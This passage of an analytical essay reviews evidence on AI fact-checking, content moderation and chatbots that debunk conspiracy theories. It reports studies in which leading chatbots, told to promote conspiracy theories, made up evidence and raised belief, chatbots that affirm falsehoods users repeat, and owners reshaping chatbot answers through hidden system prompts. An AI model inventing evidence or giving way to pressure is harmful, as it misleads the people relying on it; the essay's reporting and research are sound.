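*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports similar experiments with GPT-5.1 and live web search. Each of 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, then rated it again. The researchers had given the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, partly by restricting the news sites they could search. The chatbots still judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the slant and the type of headline.

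After a correct verdict, trust in true headlines rose by about one point on the scale, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8, even when the chatbot's political leaning differed from the user's. But when a chatbot wrongly labeled a true headline false, trust in that headline also fell by about a point. People followed the verdict whether or not it was right, much as they had in the older study. The newer chatbots helped more mainly because their verdicts were correct more often.

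Expressions of doubt had less consistent effects. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, the reverse of what happened with ChatGPT 3.5. For true headlines, they lowered trust in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other.

Chatbots are probably somewhat less effective than these results suggest. No control group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some people may have changed their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. The false headlines also came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites if possible, so they could often find a published answer.

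A second study, *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, had similar results. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, verdicts from Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The experiment tested verdicts on single posts, whereas other researchers have had chatbots argue against people's false beliefs in long conversations.

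### Why 55% agreement is better than it sounds

Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts users had asked about in 2025. Grok's public replies agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a newer version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

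If experts disagree that often, even an excellent checker couldn't agree with all of them, so the 55% figure doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 45% of the time. Many disagreements are also matters of degree. Grok and Perplexity gave different ratings to nearly half of the posts they both rated, but one called a post true and the other called it false in only 13.6% of cases.

Disagreement among fact-checkers doesn't fully explain Grok's disagreements with them, because experts may disagree about borderline posts while a chatbot gets clear ones wrong. The versions of Grok that xAI sells to developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than its public replies did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. xAI could apparently have given people on X a better fact-checker.

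Wack and Warren provide newer data, from January and February 2026. They had Perplexity judge a sample of posts on which Grok had already given a verdict. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of accuracy, since two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

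Their more surprising finding is that, of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% to be true. Other fact-checking systems seldom confirm posts that people doubt. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles give a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True", and X's rules don't allow Community Notes to show a note that merely confirms a post. If Grok's verdicts are mostly right, it is meeting a need that human fact-checkers have largely ignored, and DeVerna's first experiment suggests that this could do a lot of good.

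Grok also covers far more posts, since only 3.3% of the posts people asked it about had a visible Community Note. But a note appears to everyone who sees the post, while Grok's replies usually reached small audiences, according to Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) in *Asking Grok*. They also found that 77% of the people who called on Grok, for any purpose, did so only once during the nearly three months they studied.

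### Audits of chatbots on the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

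The 45% figure includes answers that are correct but credit the wrong newspaper, so the 20% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a story is true. The study also found some improvement since an earlier BBC test. Its figures describe the assistants of 2025, and the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

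NewsGuard's audits are a harder test, because every question concerns a false claim. For each of ten claims, its researchers write a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to elicit misinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

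NewsGuard's headline leaves out that the chatbots also debunked the claim on a larger share of prompts, 65%, up from 51% in 2024. Over the same year, the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Web access and a greater willingness to answer had produced more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so users had reason to trust each answer a little less.

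NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. This may be an improvement on earlier rounds, but each round uses only ten claims, so a few easy ones could account for the difference. The choice of chatbot matters more. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated falsehoods 10% of the time and Perplexity nearly half the time.

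The newest test is also the most favourable to chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, they failed to challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

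NPR left out malicious prompts, so its figures can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's. It was also lenient towards search engines. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, though a user could easily have clicked a false link on a page that passed. Search is the right comparison because most people who don't ask a chatbot will look the claim up themselves or not check it at all.

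### Settled claims and breaking news

NPR used falsehoods that NewsGuard had already investigated, but chatbots do worse when nobody has published a correction yet. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had addressed.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put neutral questions to several chatbots about claims they were checking, just before they published their own articles. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Grok also mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. Most of the errors involved pictures or video, an area where deepfake detectors are also weak.

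Full Fact didn't publish the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. It used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models through developer channels. OpenAI objected that this isn't the normal ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks of many of the claims were probably already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have done at the time.

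The chatbots' accuracy depended partly on when they were asked. When Full Fact's reporters repeated their questions after publishing their article, the chatbots often corrected themselves and cited it. All those that had treated the Ryanair picture as real now called it fake. But some mistakes remained, and Grok replaced one error about Zohran Mamdani with another, saying he wasn't the mayor of New York.

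The same pattern appears in wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok giving inaccurate and contradictory answers about events as they unfolded. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok, during the 2026 conflict, sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers citing professional fact-checkers.

Chatbots still have part of the problem that limited Squash, because they are much more reliable when a person has already checked the claim. If fact-checking organisations keep shrinking, chatbots may get worse at judging new claims even as the models improve.

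### Who controls the answers

Any company that owns a commercial chatbot can change its replies without asking anyone. The simplest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to each conversation and that users normally don't see.

Grok is the best-documented case. In 2025 a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

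The New York Times tested whether this was an isolated change. According to The Decoder, Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left (summarised in FlowingData, 2025). Musk could evidently shift Grok's answers, but not always in the direction he wanted.

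Those questions were about political opinions, but another change that July was closer to fact-checking. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Such an instruction can alter verdicts on many claims at once by changing which sources the chatbot relies on. Users also found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions. xAI then appears to have removed this behaviour, according to AINews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*.

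Other evidence suggests that Grok hadn't become a partisan fact-checker. Renault and colleagues found that in 2025 both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier research. Musk's changes to Grok hadn't removed that pattern by September.

Governments can own chatbots too, and the Trump administration launched one on America.gov in September 2026. A day later, Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reported CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale's finding that the chatbot at first corrected the president's false claims but then apparently stopped. If Dale is right, this is a clearer case than any involving Grok, because the change affected statements of fact.

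Outsiders often can't establish why a chatbot's answers changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. When asked about abortion, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. The data can't show whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the comparison, because xAI no longer lets people query Grok 3.

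## Chatbots that talk people out of false beliefs

People who ask Grok about a post usually haven't made up their minds. Someone who is sure that NASA faked the moon landing has less reason to ask, and many psychologists doubted that evidence would persuade such a person anyway. They thought conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, met needs such as feeling in control or belonging to a group, so believers would ignore facts that threatened the theory.

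Since 2024, researchers have instructed LLMs to argue with people who hold false beliefs and tested whether those people change their minds. This is the strongest experimental evidence in favour of AI in any of the eight cases, because the researchers randomly assigned participants, included control groups and measured what people believed.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Across two studies, the researchers kept about 2,000 people whose initial rating was 50 or above.

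The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" that person to abandon the theory. A randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first study, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. The often-quoted figure of 20% means that the average believer's confidence fell by about a fifth, for example from 80 to 64, not that one believer in five gave up the theory. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

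Costello and colleagues contacted the first study's participants after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

Unlike most developers in the earlier cases, Costello's team underestimated their own tool. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, the result was four to five times larger than they had expected, so they rechecked all the data.

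The model also seems to have persuaded people honestly. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. According to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*, when participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MKUltra mind-control experiments, the model confirmed it and supplied more evidence. Some conspiracy theories are true, so a chatbot that argued against all of them would sometimes leave people less well informed.

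In June 2026 the journal Science issued a formal warning about the paper, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The number of believers in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but belief still dropped by about 20% and the effect still lasted two months.

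Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the faulty dataset.

### Facts, tone or trust in the machine

The chatbot might have succeeded because of its evidence, its polite tone or people's belief that machines are impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment included 1,290 believers.

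| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, which evidently worked less well. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so tone and framing may still contribute slightly.

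The effect was no larger among participants who were told the AI's aim, which eases a common worry that people in such studies may report whatever they think the researchers want. If they were doing so, knowing the aim should have made the apparent effect larger.

A second experiment, with 903 believers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. A full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, while a conversation about an unrelated topic reduced it by 1.4. A single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a back-and-forth.

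Trust in AI helps but isn't essential. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found a larger effect among people who trusted AI more, but still a 10.7-point effect among those with fairly low trust. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human.

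Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as persuasive as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people could supply it for every theory a stranger might name. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that even experts are less persuasive than AI in written conversations.

The approach also works on political beliefs closely tied to identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Fact-checking reduced their confidence in those claims, whether the AI tailored its arguments to their information or their values. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the finding to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

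Methods other than supplying counterevidence may also work. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, believers held their theories less firmly after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on their uncertainties.

### Arguing before the facts are known

Most of these theories were old, and people had already published evidence against them. Chatbots that check claims do worse when nobody has published a correction yet, so persuasion might also fail soon after an event.

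*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with an unrelated conversation, arguing with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 points among 472 people in the first experiment and 7.5 points among 1,042 in the second. These effects are smaller than those for old theories, but the conversation reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of the known facts did.

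After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The LLM used facts less than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution and asked questions. This is reasonable, because someone who is 80% sure of a plot without evidence is probably too confident. But the experiment's measure of success was any fall in belief, which would have counted even if investigators had later uncovered a plot.

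Evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later theories. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months later, participants who had argued with the LLM were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church, but participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month after the experiment.

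### When the chatbot argues for the falsehood

If seemingly relevant facts change people's minds, an LLM that invents facts might be just as persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

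One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o made up evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then had the model correct its false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

That was an extreme case, but the averages were also large. The table gives the change in belief, in points, for each model.

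| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made hardly any difference. In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it, and ended with slightly more trust in AI.

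When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other newer models complied in at least 88% of conversations. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but most leading models in early 2026 did not resist it.

### How large an advantage truth has

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage in average belief. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to debunk barely changed, but its ability to mislead fell by almost two-thirds. This gave truth an advantage of about 6 points.

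Only about half of that gap came from weaker arguments for the theory. The model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Among comparable conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking was about 3 points more effective than promoting the theory.

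Accurate statements can still mislead if the speaker selects them carefully or leaves out context. Even the unconstrained GPT-4o made mostly accurate claims when promoting theories, with only 23% rated false.

The AI was better at debunking theories than promoting them on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the fourth experiment, people were asked to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI debunked it. After the AI promoted a theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people are more careful about what they repeat in public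 than about what they privately believe.

Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, they left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been before the AI misled them. But people received the correction immediately and learned that the AI had deceived them, which would rarely happen outside a laboratory. Community Notes typically appear after most of a post's viewers have already seen it.

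*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the changes that made LLMs more persuasive on political issues also made them less accurate. A likely reason is that LLMs persuade mainly by supplying many relevant claims, and a model pushed to supply more will include weaker ones. A developer who wanted an honest debunker would therefore have to test its accuracy separately from its persuasiveness.

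### Who would start the conversation

In the experiments, researchers recruited the believers, asked for their theories and started the conversations. Outside a study, somebody else has to do this.

Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to such a chatbot, as Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported. They claimed that many believers can change their minds when they see good enough evidence, and the experiments support this. They gave no date by which chatbots would reduce conspiracy beliefs in society, so there is no such forecast to score.

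The best evidence on voluntary use comes from debunkbot.com, a public version of the chatbot that the researchers launched with their paper. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that the site had more than 30,000 visitors in about four months, but that the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Of those who finished and gave their party preference, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Dollman considers Democrats and highly educated people the least associated with conspiracy theories.

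About 61% of these users became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start and finish at 100% confidence. The website had no control group, and some visitors were joking or had never believed the theory, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from the experiments.

A chatbot can greatly reduce false beliefs among the people who use it and still have little effect overall if few people take part. Suppose 1,000 believers see an invitation to talk to the chatbot, 20 of them finish a conversation, and the confidence of those 20 falls by an average of 12 points. Average confidence among the 1,000 then falls by only about a quarter of a point.

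The researchers suggested reaching people when they search for terms related to a conspiracy theory. Their later finding about single messages makes this easier, since a search page could show one answer without starting a conversation. But that message responded to reasons the participant had just written down, and a search query reveals much less about a person's reasons. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, told Axios that the chatbots would become the subject of new conspiracy theories, which would scare off the people they were meant to reach.

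Teachers have used DebunkBot in lessons on critical thinking, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In a lesson, students don't have to seek out the chatbot themselves, though many of them won't believe the theory under discussion.

General-purpose chatbots may have the best chance of reaching believers, because people already use them for other things and may mention a theory in passing. They don't normally have instructions to change anyone's mind, and some give way under pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses.

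People who hold false beliefs may also discount what a general chatbot tells them. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. People who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible than others did. Wang didn't measure changes in belief, so sceptics may still have learnt something from answers they rated poorly.

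The companies that own these chatbots could instruct them to challenge false theories whenever a user raises one. They could also instruct the chatbots to promote false theories, without having to recruit an audience. A field trial could turn on the instruction to challenge false theories for randomly chosen users and later survey everyone in both groups, including those who never mentioned a theory. It would measure how many believers the chatbot reached as well as how many it persuaded.

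## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

The table below gives the status of one promise from each case, judged by its wording. Most cases included several promises, so choosing a different one could change the status. For example, Full Fact's forecast of practical tools came true, but its fully automated fact-checker missed its deadline.

| Case | Promise | Deadline | Best measure of the outcome | Result | Status |
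|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook | AI will flag hate speech more accurately, with fewer errors | April 2028 | Share of views that are of hate speech; share of removals that are mistakes | Exposure halved by 2021, but 10–20% of removals may have been mistakes in late 2024 | Still open |
| Moderation in 2020 | YouTube's removals without human review will include mistakes | None | Videos reinstated per 1,000 removals | Doubled in one quarter | Met |
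| Perspective | The New York Times will open 80% of articles to comments | End of 2017 | Share of articles open to comments | Roughly 30% by May 2018 | Missed |
| Automated fact-checking | Full Fact will have practical tools within months and a fully automated system within a year | 2017 | Tools that fact-checkers use | The tools arrived, but the automated system didn't | Partly met |
| Deepfake detectors | Products are 98–99% accurate | None | Accuracy on media that people had really shared | At most 94% on images and 77% on video in a 2025 test | Missed |
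| Community Notes | Notes will appeal across politics and make readers agree less with misleading claims | None | Change in agreement and reposts | Both fell, but most misleading posts get no note | Met |
| Chatbots as fact-checkers | Answers will be "maximally truth-seeking" | None | Accuracy of users' beliefs | Right verdicts help and wrong ones mislead | Too vague to score |
| Chatbots that debunk | Good evidence can change many believers' minds | None | Fall in belief compared with a control group | 12–17 points, but few believers seek out the chatbot | Met |

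Three promises came true, but none was an ambitious forecast about AI. YouTube had warned that its software would make mistakes. Twitter's researchers had set a goal for the notes that appeared, not for misinformation as a whole. Costello and colleagues published their claim with the data that supported it. The three promises with deadlines were bolder, and none has fully come true so far.

Geddes warned against studying only one kind of outcome. The warning applies to all the popular explanations for the disappointments, because a supposed cause of failure is unconvincing if the successes had it too.

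### Disagreement about the right answer

People often disagree about whether a remark is hateful or a claim is misleading, so software has no single right answer to learn. *Deciding which posts to show or hide is a human problem*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks whether a platform should hide a post from readers who would see it as promoting violence but show it to readers who would find it harmless. Kayyali (2025) writes in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that the most moderated word on Meta's platforms was "shaheed", an Arabic word with several meanings.

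This explains much of the trouble with hate speech, YouTube's mistakes in 2020 and Perspective's poor results on political speech. It also helps explain why the Times did better with similar technology. Its software only had to predict what one small team of moderators would reject, so it didn't matter much whether the public agreed with them.

Deepfake detection is the clearest case against this explanation. A video either is or isn't AI-made, yet the winning model in Facebook's contest was only 65% accurate on the hidden test. Community Notes also counts against it, because its raters disagree about politics and its algorithm uses that disagreement to choose notes.

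### Human work that software still needed

Squash could show only fact-checks that somebody had already written. Chatbots are more reliable when a fact-checker has covered the claim, and Community Notes needs volunteers to rate every note. When Facebook lost most of its reviewers in 2020, action on suicide and self-injury content on Instagram fell by 79% in a quarter.

Company cuts to the human work behind these systems could explain what happened in 2020 and the recent troubles of fact-checkers, but not the failure of Squash. Squash ran short of fact-checks while the field was still growing, and it ended three years before the number of fact-checking projects peaked. The tools had sped up parts of the job that were already quick, but people still had to do the slowest part.

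Facebook's recent record is evidence against the explanation. LLMs took over about half of the remaining review work, and overall precision rose slightly. According to heise online, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they still depend on work that people have already done. It is unclear whether that work will remain enough as slang and rules change.

### Opponents who adapt

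People adapt to get around detection and enforcement. Detectors of AI text have to cope with "humanizers", and trolls got past the Times's software by changing one word. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, told Hendrix (2024) that when platforms restricted discussion of eating disorders, communities invented slang to keep discussing them. Meta (2026) writes of its work against organised fraud, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." After sustained enforcement against scam compounds in Southeast Asia, there were signs of the operations surfacing in other countries.

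Adaptation doesn't explain Squash's failure, since no politician had to evade it. Nor does it explain the errors of 2020, which came within weeks of the reviewers' departure. Even deepfake detectors fail partly because image generators keep improving for reasons other than evading detection.

Spammers adapt constantly, but Kapoor counts spam filters among the AI that works well, because a social network overrun with spam would be useless. Software can apparently keep up with opponents if its owner has a strong enough reason to keep updating it. Hate speech may have been harder to combat, or platforms may have had less to lose from it.

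### Flattering numbers

Companies often reported success by a proxy measure. Facebook's 99% figure for terrorist propaganda is the best-known example, but Kayyali notes that Google did much the same in August 2017, when it said its systems had found over 75% of the extremist videos it removed before any person flagged them. Google didn't say how many innocent videos it had removed. Meta was still using this kind of measure in March 2026, when it said it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures don't show how many scam advertisements it missed.

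Numbers that made the software look better than it was explain why people thought the problems were nearly solved. They are a weaker explanation for why the software fell short, because the successful projects also used proxy measures. X counts how many raters find a note helpful, which isn't the same as accuracy, and the Times counted articles with comments, which doesn't show whether discussions improved.

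Measuring an outcome instead of a proxy doesn't fully show how well a tool works either. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection software. By mid-2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributed the rise to real-world events, so the software may have been as good as before, or even better.

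### Owners who change their minds

Google is closing Perspective and has stopped displaying fact-checks in its search results, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme. These decisions explain why some useful tools didn't last, but not why the early results were disappointing. Facebook was investing heavily in moderation in the years when, according to the leaked estimate, it acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech.

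Companies kept some kinds of automation. In 2020 EFF asked platforms to treat their emergency use of automated moderation as temporary, but in July 2026 it called the practice "a permanent feature" of how platforms govern speech. Companies have tended to keep software that reduces their own labour costs and to drop services that mostly benefited other people. Community Notes fits this pattern fairly well, since unpaid volunteers do much of the work.

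A system's owner can also help by changing how it uses the system, as when Meta cut its mistakes in 2025 by relying less on some of its automated systems.

### Technology that came too early

A day after Zuckerberg began testifying in April 2018, EFF objected that automated systems were far from doing a moderator's job "accurately, efficiently, or at scale". It cited sarcasm, irony, regional slang and changing social norms as obstacles. This was a fair description of the software at the time, but LLMs now do much of that job at Meta.

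The strongest evidence that earlier projects were premature comes from tasks that researchers have tested with both old and new software. OpenAI's detector caught 26% of AI-written passages in early 2023, and within about two years the best commercial detectors caught nearly all AI-written text that hadn't been disguised. ChatGPT 3.5 gave the right verdict on about half of the headlines in one experiment, while newer chatbots with web search were right on at least 80% in another. The two experiments used different headlines, and the newer chatbots could often find a published fact-check, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

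Image detectors are a partial exception, since the best model in the hardest 2026 test caught only 60% of the fakes. In other cases, better technology wouldn't have solved the main problem. GPT-4 could already argue well with conspiracy theorists in 2024, but few of them visited the website. Most misleading posts got no Community Note, although the notes could already change what readers agreed with.

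"Too early" can also excuse any failed promise unless its defenders say how much better the technology needs to be. It doesn't excuse a forecast with a date, since the forecaster chose the date. Still, it explains the record of the software itself better than the other five explanations do, though it is much less helpful for explaining how many people the software reached or how long it lasted.

### When a machine can check the answer

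In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could accept the proof without trusting Claude or reading every line. They only had to make sure that the computer had checked the right statement, and mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means.

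Such a check also makes it easier to produce good answers. A developer can let an AI system try thousands of times and keep whatever passes, without paying anyone to judge the attempts. No program can certify that a joke is hateful or a caption misleading. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that LLMs still have trouble with sarcasm. The lack of an automatic check may be why, and the availability of one in mathematics may be why Claude could help prove a famous conjecture.

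Matching known files is the closest thing to a mechanical check in content moderation. Software such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, can recognise copies of an image once a person has judged it illegal.

In some cases, even matching resolves only part of the question. YouTube's Content ID finds copies of copyrighted material, but a copy may be legal, for instance in a review. Narayanan told Hendrix that the system was so broad it could take down videos that broke no rules, and that YouTube responded more to copyright holders than to ordinary users. Similarly, software can use the signature on a provenance record to verify who signed a photograph, but not whether its caption is true.

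### Is moderation a technical problem?

Narayanan and Kapoor devote a chapter of their book to why AI can't fix social media. Narayanan told Hendrix that the limitations "were not about how well the technology works" but about what people want from moderation. He was persuaded by Facebook's removal of the famous Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Facebook's policy staff had discussed that specific photograph, decided against allowing it and put it in the training materials for moderators, so even a perfect classifier would have removed it. Many people had wrongly assumed that the photograph was removed because a clumsy classifier had detected only nudity.

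They think AI is useful for moderation. Kapoor thinks it is already very good at detecting what is in an image, and they expect it to take over much of the grim work that moderators do in poorer countries. But they think people will still have to decide what a platform allows, hear appeals and notice new kinds of speech that the rules don't cover.

Dave Willner, who has worked on trust and safety policy for OpenAI, is more optimistic about LLMs, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. OpenAI has also promoted GPT-4 for developing and applying content policies. Because an LLM can follow a written rule, changing the rule doesn't require thousands of new labelled examples. If an LLM applies any written rule consistently, each community could write its own, and people wouldn't have to agree on one rule for everybody.

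Meta's results support part of this. Its LLMs made fewer errors than reviewers in its tests, and Meta credits them with reducing views of adult nudity. However, Meta tests new systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible way to check whether a model applies Meta's rules, but removing the napalm photograph would have counted as correct under it.

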